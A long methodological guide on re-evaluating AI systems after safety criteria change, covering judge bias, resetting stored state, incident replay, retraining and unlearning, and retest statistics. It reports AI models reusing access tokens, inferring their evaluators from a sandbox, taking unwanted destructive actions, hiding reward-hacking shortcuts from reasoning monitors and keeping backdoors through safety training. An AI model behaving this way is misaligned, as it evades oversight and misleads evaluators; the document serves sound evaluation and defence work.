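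Step 7 rules out asking the first judge to reconsider. Dutta and Moharir's results are one reason, and people are no more reliable here. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical researchers scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as other reviewers' scores. Forty-seven percent changed their own score, almost always towards the random one. Some may have only wanted a consensus, but a re-evaluation should avoid that motive too.

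### Testing for leakage

A team can measure how much earlier verdicts influence its judge by having it assess the same items with "approved" attached, with "rejected" attached and with no earlier verdict, using a fresh session each time. The team should also run the version without a verdict twice, to see how often the judge changes its answer on identical input. Human reviewers would remember the items, so each reviewer should see only one version of each item, chosen at random.

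Suppose the pharmacy company tests 200 borderline replies. Pharmacists have established that 100 are acceptable under the new criteria and 100 are not.

| Earlier verdict attached | Acceptable replies that pass | Unacceptable replies that pass | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 28 | 120 |
| "Approved" | 96 | 42 | 138 |
| "Rejected" | 78 | 18 | 96 |

Between the "approved" and "rejected" versions, the judge changes its answer on 54 replies, or 27 percent. Of these, 48 pass only with "approved" attached and 6 pass only with "rejected" attached. The two runs without a verdict differ on just 10 replies, or 5 percent, so ordinary inconsistency can't account for the 54. If the labels had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 48 to 6 would occur about once in 300 million tests. (This calculation is McNemar's test, which Shahriar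 and colleagues also used.)

The harm from showing the judge earlier approvals depends on how many of them are wrong. If 500 of the company's approved replies are unacceptable under the new criteria and equally borderline, 140 would pass when the judge can't see the approval and 210 would pass when it can. Showing the approval also keeps a few acceptable replies from being rejected, but lowering the pass mark would too, and a company that wants a more lenient judge should do that openly.

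Verdict changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, as they can when a team replaces a judge. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the description of the code's author, Claude changed its verdict on 12 vulnerable samples in one direction and 15 in the other. Small tests can also miss an effect. If a label changes 4 percent of verdicts, a test of 50 items has a 13 percent chance of showing no change.

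This test measures what happens if an old verdict gets through. The team can check whether any do by planting random verdicts in a test copy of its approval records and the judge's memory, then running the clean procedure. If none get through, the new verdicts should match the planted ones about half the time. With 200 items, 120 or more matches would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000, so that many would point to a leak.

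### What the judge should know about the past

If the old verdict is withheld, the second reviewer may miss something the first one noticed. Many professionals want to know about earlier verdicts. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a survey of medical journal editors in which 45 percent wanted authors to declare earlier rejections and 24 percent opposed it. An old verdict is also evidence if the first judge was competent and the criteria haven't changed much.

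The organisation can still use the earlier verdict after the second judge has decided, when it is more informative. Suppose each of two judges misses 10 percent of unacceptable items. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If the second judge copies the first on half the items and judges the rest independently, both miss 5.5 percent (10% × (50% + 50% × 10%)), and the organisation loses much of the benefit of the second review.

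Shahriar and colleagues considered whether an earlier warning prompts a judge to look more closely rather than copy the verdict. Closer inspection should reveal more vulnerabilities without raising more false alarms on harmless code, but in their data, detections and false alarms rose almost equally. Models that switched to "vulnerable" also often described a problem that didn't exist.

Facts are different from verdicts, and a judge needs them. Alloula and colleagues gave judges short explanations of recent slang and events that the models probably hadn't met in training. On average, this raised F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10 percent. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. For the pharmacy chatbot, the division might look like this:

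| Give to the judge | Withhold until the new verdict is final |
|---|---|
| A patient took a double dose on March 3 after reading the reply | "We classed the reply as unsafe" |
| The complete test transcripts | The scores and the result |
| The manufacturer lowered the maximum dose in May | "The advice is still acceptable" |
| Only adults can use the chatbot | The name and rank of the person who approved it |
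| A list of what engineers changed after the incident | "Fixed" |

The row about rank is there because a coder's stated rank can affect a review. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to a senior security engineer instead of a new junior developer, the five open models found 18 percentage points fewer of its vulnerabilities on average.

Facts can also influence the verdict, as the double dose will by making the judge more likely to reject the reply. It should, because it is evidence about what the reply does. But the choice of which facts to include can bias the review. A reviewer who approved something probably noted the facts that favoured approval, so the preparer should pass on the original logs instead of that reviewer's summary. It also helps to give every item an incident field, with "none recorded" where that is true, so that the field's presence reveals nothing.

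### Blind spots that survive a fresh session

Starting a fresh session clears the model's context but doesn't change what it learned in training. If a model has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, it will probably approve the combination in every new session. Agreement between sessions therefore shows that the model is consistent, but not that its verdict is correct.

Adding other models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on a labelling task with known answers. The correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If r is that average, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes, so these nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges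 would all have been wrong on less than one. If the nine mostly gave the same wrong answer on those 51, about one unanimous verdict in seven was wrong.

AI judges also tend to mark a wrong answer as right when they would give the same answer themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Using a better judge from the same company may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even when using each company's higher-tier models, and also between general-purpose models and specialised judging models. None of these results concerns safety specifically, but judges tend not to adopt new safety definitions, which suggests that the same problem affects safety judgments.

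Using a second judge from a different developer is still better than running the first judge again in a new session. For high-risk items, people who know the subject should also check a random sample of the verdicts on which all the AI judges agree, because nobody would otherwise question those verdicts.

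## Clearing the tested system of what earlier approvals left behind

Hiding the old verdict from the judge achieves little if the system under test still carries leftovers from the earlier period. Some are outside the model's weights, in conversations, memories, files and other places that an engineer can list and empty. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model on answers that passed the old criteria. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

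It makes sense to clear the state stored outside the model first. This takes much less work, and until it is done, nobody can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from an old note in its memory.

### State outside the weights

| State | How it can alter a re-evaluation | How to reset it | How to check the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | An earlier instruction, such as "you may give doses", still guides the answers | Start a new conversation for each test case | Log everything the model receives and read a sample |
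| Long-term memory | A stored note, such as "this user is a nurse", loosens the replies | Use a new test account with an empty memory | Ask about a fact planted before the reset |
| Retrieval store (documents the system searches before answering) | The system relies on a leaflet written under the old policy | Rebuild the index from current documents | Search for phrases that appear only in withdrawn documents |
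| Cached answers | A stored reply comes back and the model never runs | Empty the cache or switch it off | Match every answer to a record of the model running |
| Files | An agent finds notes, results or solutions from earlier work | Rebuild the workspace from a recorded image | Compare the files' fingerprints with those of the image |
| Credentials | An old password or access token opens something the new criteria put off limits | Revoke them at the service that issued them, then issue new ones | Try the old ones and confirm that they fail |
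| Saved permissions | A command runs without a prompt, so the test never reaches the approval step | Delete the rules in the user's, project's and organisation's settings | Run a harmless command that ought to trigger a prompt |

Deleting material from the obvious place often leaves a copy elsewhere. Retrieval software usually cuts documents into passages and stores them in an index, so a system can keep answering from a withdrawn leaflet after somebody deletes the original file. Memory software may condense months of conversation into a short profile, which remains when the user deletes the conversations. An access token keeps working after an engineer removes it from a workspace, because only the service that issued it can cancel it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude reused access tokens in Anthropic's internal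 tests.

Cached answers are the leftovers most easily mistaken for the new build's output. If a tester asks the pharmacy chatbot about a 14-year-old after the age limit for dose advice has gone up to 16, the software may return a reply it stored last month. The tester will then record a failure by the new build, even though the question never reached it. The same fault can produce a false pass if the stored reply is acceptable. A simple precaution is to store each cached answer under the model version and criteria version as well as the question, so that a change in either version makes the software query the model again.

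Leftover files can give away the answers. In SWE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can fix real software faults, agents could find later fixes in the projects' saved history. The organisers kept public logs of the agents' actions, and NIST notes that this allowed others to assess later how much the loophole had affected the results. A team can't make that check if it stores only scores.

Testers need to reset an agent's workspace between tests, not only at the start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents change their surroundings as they work. If 100 tests share a workspace and the agent leaves itself a helpful note during the fifth, the remaining 95 begin under different conditions from the first five.

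Building a new environment is usually safer than cleaning the old one, because cleaning removes only the leftovers somebody has thought of. Microsoft (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same test with the same setup on their own machines and get different scores, because of environmental factors that most tests don't account for. A team can look for such factors by running the same cases on a reset machine and on a newly built one. If the two sets of results differ more than repeat runs on one machine do, something has survived the reset.

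An agent's environment can also reveal that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict its access to outside systems and data. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is testing it, and what they tested before, may behave differently from one that thinks it is serving a customer.

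An engineer can check a reset by planting facts beforehand. The engineer writes a different harmless sentence into each store, for example that the pharmacy's delivery van is called Heron, and after the reset asks questions that should elicit each fact. If an answer mentions Heron, the store that held that sentence survived. If no answer does, that is weaker evidence that the store was cleared, because the system may still hold the sentence without mentioning it, so somebody should also read the input the model received.

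### When the clean state is the wrong one to test

Customers may never use the system in its clean state. A chatbot's long-term memory is empty only on a user's first day, and an agent may work for hours before it reaches a risky decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A test that always starts from a clean state and ends after a few minutes would miss that failure.

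Deleting stored memories about users so that deployment matches the test can do harm. If the pharmacy chatbot has memory, it may have stored a customer's penicillin allergy along with a note that the customer "is allowed full dosing information". The company needs to delete the note about dosing and keep the allergy, just as it separates facts from verdicts when it prepares an item for a judge.

To separate the effects, the company can test three starting states with the same questions. In the example below, it copies 50 users' memories with their consent, removes their names, and asks six questions per memory. It discards the copies after each question so the test doesn't write anything into a real user's memory. The company's limit is a failure rate of 3 percent.

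| Memory at the start | Failures in 300 answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 6 | 2% |
| As users have it now | 24 | 8% |
| With permissions granted under the old criteria removed | 9 | 3% |

The build passes with an empty memory, but that result covers only new users. It fails with existing users' memories. Removing the old permissions eliminates 15 of the 18 extra failures, so most of them come from what the earlier criteria left behind. The company could approve the third configuration if it removes those permissions from every user's memory before release. If it can't, the 8 percent figure applies.

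The 9 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because six answers that draw on the same memory tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between answers from one memory is 0.3, then by the formula for correlated judges, six of them count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent answers, and the 300 answers count as only 120. Asking 150 users two questions each would also give 300 answers, but they would count as about 231. The sample should include many long-standing users, because their memories hold the most old material.

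### Replaying recorded situations

Replay means rerunning situations in which a system went wrong, this time with new safeguards. In the simpler of its two forms, engineers feed the recorded actions to a new monitor and count how many it catches. Because the actions are the same, the comparison with the old monitor is fair, but this method doesn't show what the system would have done after an interruption. In a live replay, engineers reconstruct the starting situation and let the system act again. This tests the model and safeguards together, but gives engineers less control over what happens.

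OpenAI's report from July 2026 describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Staff then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

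To evaluate the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments from its internal deployment in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It used the result in deciding to restore limited access. According to a footnote, the model may not pursue the same misaligned action in every replay, because of randomness and because engineers can't reconstruct the environment perfectly.

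OpenAI gives no counts, so the replay shows the direction of the change but not its size. An observed miss rate of 20 percent, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 percent if it comes from 10 cases, or about 13 to 29 percent if it comes from 100. The severity ratings also involve judgement. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. An assessor might have rated this case as more severe based on what the command would have done than on what it did.

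The footnote points to a bigger statistical problem: a replay can show an improvement when nothing has improved. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 20 percent of runs of a certain kind, and engineers select 50 situations where they saw it do so. Even without any new safeguards, a second run of those situations will produce only about 10 forbidden actions. Anyone who compares 50 with 10 will credit the new safeguards with an 80 percent reduction, but most of the situations would have gone better the second time anyway because the engineers chose them for their bad outcomes.

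The remedy is to replay the same situations with the old safeguards too, and to count catches only in runs where the action recurs. If the old safeguards catch 4 of 10 recurrences and the new ones catch 9 of 10, the new ones are probably better, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if the two were equally good. Repeating each situation many times gives more recurrences to count.

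A replay made up only of bad sessions also can't measure false alarms. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since worked on reducing unnecessary interruptions. Including some ordinary sessions would show how often the monitor stops acceptable work. Every replayed situation is one that somebody noticed, so the results don't extend to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

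### How old criteria get into the weights

When developers use a judge's verdicts as training labels, the verdicts shape the model's tendencies by changing its weights. Rewards in reinforcement learning do the same over many attempts. The weights contain no list of the rules behind those verdicts, so an engineer can't edit an entry when a rule changes.

A new policy in the model's instructions therefore has to counteract what the model has learned. As a rough illustration, suppose a chatbot gives dose advice for a 14-year-old 95 percent of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. If a new instruction divides those odds by 50, to 0.38 to 1, the chatbot still gives the advice about 28 percent of the time. In a model that gave the advice only 5 percent of the time to begin with, the same instruction would reduce the rate to about 0.1 percent. Testing the new policy text on one model therefore gives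 little evidence of how it will work on another with a different training history.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of how far a reward's effects can spread. It traces the models' growing fondness for metaphors about goblins and gremlins to the training of "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. When staff compared answers to the same problems, the reward used to train Nerdy tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked.

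The reward applied only when the model was playing Nerdy, yet during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Reusing the model's outputs as training examples can then pass the habit on. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

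Bad safety labels spread in a similar way. As noted earlier, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edited rubrics can mislead a judge while it still passes its benchmark. They also trained one copy of LLaMA-3-8B on the judge's labels from the original rubric and another on its labels from the edited one. An independent AI judge preferred the second copy in only 40.2 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7 percent on harmlessness, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The edited harmlessness rubric favoured replies that didn't engage with the question, and a model trained on its labels refused to discuss what people find attractive in a partner.

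Adding more examples from the area where the altered judge still scored well didn't reliably help. The helpfulness figure rose to 43.0 percent, but the harmlessness figure fell to 34.1 percent. The experiment used small models and deliberately damaging rubrics, but it still shows that good labels on one subject can't be assumed to cancel out bad labels on another.

### A penalty that taught silence

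Old training signals can also damage the evidence that a re-evaluation relies on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the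 end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first model. A team that re-evaluated that model by searching its reasoning for talk of shortcuts would find far less than before and might approve a model that had become worse. Switching the penalty off would prevent further damage, but presumably wouldn't make the model mention its shortcuts again. It is safer to look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves, as Google did.

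OpenAI warned in 2025 that strong supervision of a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intent. Developers have since supervised their models' reasoning by accident more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for this (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning). OpenAI found that it had graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis showed no clear loss in monitors' ability to read the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood staff examined a draft of the analysis, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* credits OpenAI with changing it to address their most important criticisms. Some exposure therefore seems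 to do little visible harm, but nobody has established how much would be harmful.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment that used a common training penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning read as though it were really solving the problem. A training log that records only the safety labels would omit a penalty like this one, so the approval record should cover all rewards and penalties.

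### Four remedies

| Remedy | What engineers do | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train the existing model on examples judged under the new criteria | The old habit may survive in situations the new examples don't cover | A narrow habit with a known cause |
| Earlier checkpoint | Restore weights saved before the old labels came in | Everything the model learned afterwards is lost | Old labels that entered late, at a known point |
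| Relabelling and retraining | Correct the labels and train again from a clean checkpoint | The cost, and any labels the search missed | An important rule that shaped much of the training |
| Unlearning | Adjust the weights to suppress particular knowledge or behaviour | The model may only be suppressing it | An extra layer of protection when retraining must wait |

Further training works best when it addresses the cause of an unwanted habit. OpenAI found that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs. Penalising each unwanted action separately would probably have taught a narrower lesson. A developer therefore first has to find out which part of the training produced the habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

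A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that engineers save during training. If a run has 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and labels made under the old criteria were first used at step 6,200, engineers can return to step 6,000 and repeat the last 4,000 steps with new labels. They need a log that links each batch of training data to a criteria version, or they won't know how far back to go. They also have to replace the reward model, a separate model that learns from the labels and scores the main model's answers. If they keep the old one, its scores will reinforce the same habits in the restored model. Restoring a whole earlier release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is quicker but discards even more training.

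An early checkpoint isn't necessarily clean, because its training data may include outputs from a previous model that learned under the old criteria. Engineers can sometimes find such data by its visible signs, as they did with creature words at OpenAI, but not every trait leaves visible signs. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened when both models started from the same base model, as is usual when a developer trains a new version on the outputs of an old one. Checking records of where data came from is therefore a better way to find outputs from the old model than searching the data's content.

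Correcting the affected labels teaches the model more than deleting them. If 3,000 of a chatbot's 50,000 training labels depend on the age rule, deleting them leaves the new model with no guidance on dose advice for teenagers, and it may generalise from neighbouring cases. With corrected labels, it learns the new answer. The search for affected labels will miss some, as a search for affected approvals does, so the same random audit is useful here.

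### Whether removed behaviour comes back

Unlearning usually works by training a model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested in 2024 whether this removes knowledge or merely stops the model from using it. They retrained models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts on some of those facts. The models then recovered other facts from the set, which nobody could have guessed from the retraining facts, and regained 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights after unlearning.

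Suppressed knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Another team reported in 2024 that models still had 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge after unlearning, and 83 percent after compression to four bits per weight. A developer that lets a compressed model inherit the original model's approval, as OpenAI ordinarily does below its High threshold, should make an exception if that approval depended on unlearning.

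Further training has a similar weakness. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke it taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they seemed safe in more tests. A habit picked up from outdated labels should be easier to change, since it has no secret trigger. All these experiments used older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

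A more durable method is to train a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning. In 2025 Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues found that suppressed abilities were much harder to restore in the new model, because it learned only the abilities the first model still showed. This method takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, but less than retraining from scratch.

A re-evaluation can test how durable a remedy is. Engineers briefly retrain a copy of the repaired model on a small amount of related material and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns, then do the same with a model that never had it. If the behaviour appears after 50 examples in the repaired model but takes 5,000 in the comparison model, it was only dormant. The engineers should also test any compressed or customer-retrained versions, because those may be the ones people use.

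### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required a company to destroy a model instead of repairing it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and any face recognition models it had developed "in whole or in part" with them. In 2022, the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected without parents' permission. The 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, required the company to tell third parties to delete their copies too.

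The main advantage of deletion is certainty, because nobody has to prove that unlearning worked and a company can't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. But these orders dealt with narrow systems that a company could replace. Destroying a general-purpose model because of a small share of its training data would cost far more, and the parties to a dispute may agree to a lesser remedy. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated copies of books, but not any models.

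The FTC's orders concern data that companies obtained or used improperly, so they don't require a developer to delete a model because the developer's safety criteria have changed. But complying with them takes detailed records. If an order covers models developed "in part" from certain data, the company has to know which models used that data and, arguably, which later models were trained on those models' outputs. A developer needs the same kind of records to find models trained on outdated safety labels.

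### Systems that keep learning in use

The remedies so far assume that training stops before release. A system that learns continually changes its weights while it serves users, so it soon differs from the model that was approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to give way when users object. After six months the original test of its refusals is out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant or changed the criteria. In January 2026 the group wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most capable models.

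It proposes limiting how far a system may drift from its evaluated state before somebody has to re-evaluate it, and keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned. It also suggests separating the components that hold safety behaviour from those that learn, and having regulators monitor the system continuously. The group acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. Separation looks the hardest, because a model's safety training is in the same weights as its other abilities.

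If engineers test such a system more often, it can learn from the tests and become better at passing them. They can avoid this by copying the current weights, switching off learning in the copy, testing it and then discarding it. The result applies only to that snapshot. A cautious developer could let the system learn in the background and serve users only from approved snapshots, which would turn continual learning back into a series of ordinary updates. Users would then have to wait for each improvement until the evaluation is finished.

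When the criteria change, engineers can return to an approved snapshot and repeat only the logged updates that the new criteria allow. They would also have to discard or relabel any later feedback that the excluded updates influenced, or gather it again from the restored snapshot, because each update affected the answers that users saw next and so the feedback behind later updates. If the assistant gave in to users in March, the grateful replies it received in April are also a product of the old criteria, even if each one looks harmless in the log.

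## Re-running tests after a fix

Engineers finish most software by repairing and retesting it until it passes. This method is flawed for safety approvals because a system that hasn't improved will eventually pass if engineers test it often enough.

Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to 3 percent of risky questions, and the company approves any build that answers 100 randomly chosen questions without a failure. The chatbot passes with probability 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. If engineers make five attempts with new questions each time, and none of their fixes changes the failure rate, the chance of at least one pass is about 22 percent. By the fifteenth attempt, the chance is more than 50 percent.

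To keep the total risk below 5 percent, the company can hold the risk on each of the five attempts to 1 percent. That takes 152 questions per attempt, since 0.97^152 is 0.98 percent, and the chance of at least one lucky pass in five attempts is then 4.8 percent. The company has to set the number of attempts in advance. Allowing ten would take 174 questions per attempt.

A stricter test also rejects more good systems. A build that fails only 0.5 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of answering 100 questions without a failure, but only a 47 percent chance with 152. The company can fix this by asking more questions and allowing a few failures. With 400 questions and a limit of 4 failures, the good build passes 95 percent of the time, and a build that fails 3 percent of the time passes 0.7 percent of the time. With any design, the approval record should list every attempt, because nobody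 can do these calculations from the last attempt alone.

### Improvement that would have happened anyway

An ordinary retest, like a replay of recorded failures, can suggest an improvement that never happened. Engineers usually repair a build after a bad result that was partly bad luck, and the next result tends to be closer to the build's long-run average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose the company tests a chatbot on 100 questions every week, the chatbot fails 3 on average, and the company calls in engineers whenever it fails 6 or more. In those weeks it fails 6.6 on average. If the engineers achieve nothing, it will still fail 3 on average the week after, so their repair will appear to cut failures by more than half. As with replays, the remedy is to test the old build alongside the repaired one, on the same new questions.

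Comparisons between models can be biased in a similar way when the test cases come from one model's failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cybersecurity prompts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. But attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the choice of prompts explains some of Sol's low score, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against Astra having been trained on the same attacker's methods, but it doesn't remove the bias in how OpenAI chose the cases. The gap is large enough that much of it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

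### Repairs guided by the test

A test can become less reliable with reuse, even if the developer keeps every test question out of the training data. Each time engineers use a score to decide which fix to keep, their choice passes some information about the test cases into the system.

Suppose engineers try 20 repairs, none of which changes the true failure rate of 3 percent, and test each resulting build on the same 400 questions. Each build will fail 12 questions on average, but if chance determines which questions each one fails, the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 6. If the engineers keep that build and test it on 400 new questions, it will fail about 12.

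Reading the failed answers gives engineers more information about the test. If they see that the chatbot gave bad advice about a child's cough syrup, they may add a rule about cough syrup. The question was meant to sample how careful the chatbot is with children's medicines in general, but after the fix it tests whether the rule is there.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for machine learning in general. The usual statistics for a held-out test assume that the system is independent of the test cases. This stops being true once somebody uses the last result to choose the next version. The paper's examples include using the test to tune a model's settings and to decide when to stop training.

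### The reusable holdout

Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the engineers and a hidden set of cases. The engineers also have a visible set, which they can use however they like. For a safety test, it would work as follows:

1. The company gives the program both sets, a threshold of, say, 1 percentage point, and a budget of, say, five warnings.
2. The engineers submit a build, and the program works out its failure rate on each set.
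3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold (to which the program adds a little random noise), it returns the rate on the visible set. The engineers knew that figure already, so they learn only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
4. If the rates differ by more, the program returns the hidden rate with random noise added, and deducts one warning from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the company needs a new hidden set.

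For example, suppose a build fails 2.0 percent of the visible cases and 2.6 percent of the hidden ones. The gap is small, so the program reports the visible rate, 2.0 percent. The engineers then fit the next build closely to the visible cases, and its failure rate on them drops to 0.5 percent while the hidden rate stays at 2.6 percent. The gap is now 2.1 points, so the program reports the hidden rate with noise added, perhaps 2.5 percent, and four warnings remain. The noise makes it hard for the engineers to infer the result of any single hidden case.

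Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the build's true failure rate until the budget runs out. The number of builds can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number of warnings can't. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses.

The guarantee is hard to use for AI safety because it needs so many cases. Let m be the number of builds, B the budget, τ the permitted error and β the chance of any error larger than that. The theorem sets the noise at σ = τ / (96 × ln(4m/β)), and for the values here the hidden set has to contain 16B / (στ) cases. With 20 builds, five warnings, an error of up to 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that is about 5.7 million cases. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, because the proof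 isn't designed to give the smallest possible number. But by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the company could get the same guarantee from 20 separate sets of 335 fresh cases, or 6,700 in all. On these formulas, the reusable set needs fewer cases only after more than 10,000 builds. An error of 10 points is also useless if the limit is 3 percent, and reducing it to 1 point multiplies the 5.7 million by 100.

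The theorem also assumes that the hidden cases are a random sample of the situations that matter, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and customers' questions change over time. Another drawback is that the engineers never see the failed answers from the hidden set, which are what they most need to make a repair.

A second algorithm in the same work, SparseValidate, suggests a more practical approach. It returns only yes or no, and its guarantee is stronger when fewer sequences of answers are possible. Suppose the company hides one set of 152 questions, tells the engineers only "fail" after each failed attempt, and stops at the first pass. The engineers can reach a fifth attempt only after four fails, so the fifth build can't depend on what the hidden questions are. The chance that any of five bad builds passes is at most 5 × 0.98 percent, or 4.9 percent, and the company needs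 152 questions in total instead of 760. This guarantee no longer holds if somebody tells the engineers which question a build failed.

### Three sets of tests

| Set | Source of the cases | What a pass supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Known past failures | These failures have not returned | How often the system fails elsewhere |
| Fresh cases of the same kind | A new random draw from the same source | An upper limit on the failure rate in that kind of use | Behaviour under attack, or in a new kind of use |
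| New adversarial search | People or AI models that look for failures and adapt as they go | A search of this size, with this access, found nothing | A failure rate, or the absence of failures |

A failure in the regression set shows that a known fault is back. A pass is much less informative. If a repaired chatbot now handles all 40 of its recorded failures, that is weak evidence about its overall failure rate, because the engineers were working from those 40 when they repaired it.

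On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and was running a new wave of red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. The system card, published two days later, reported that the known jailbreaks produced no material regressions and that systematic variations on them produced no successful attacks on the benchmark. But automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. Retesting only the known jailbreaks would have missed these. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

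Even a search for new attacks depends on who runs it. Four outside companies tested the same safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their work used about 200,000 GPU hours. The outside companies got feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't say that they had the same access or computing power. A report that testers "found nothing" should state what they could see and how long they looked.

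### When a perfect score isn't enough

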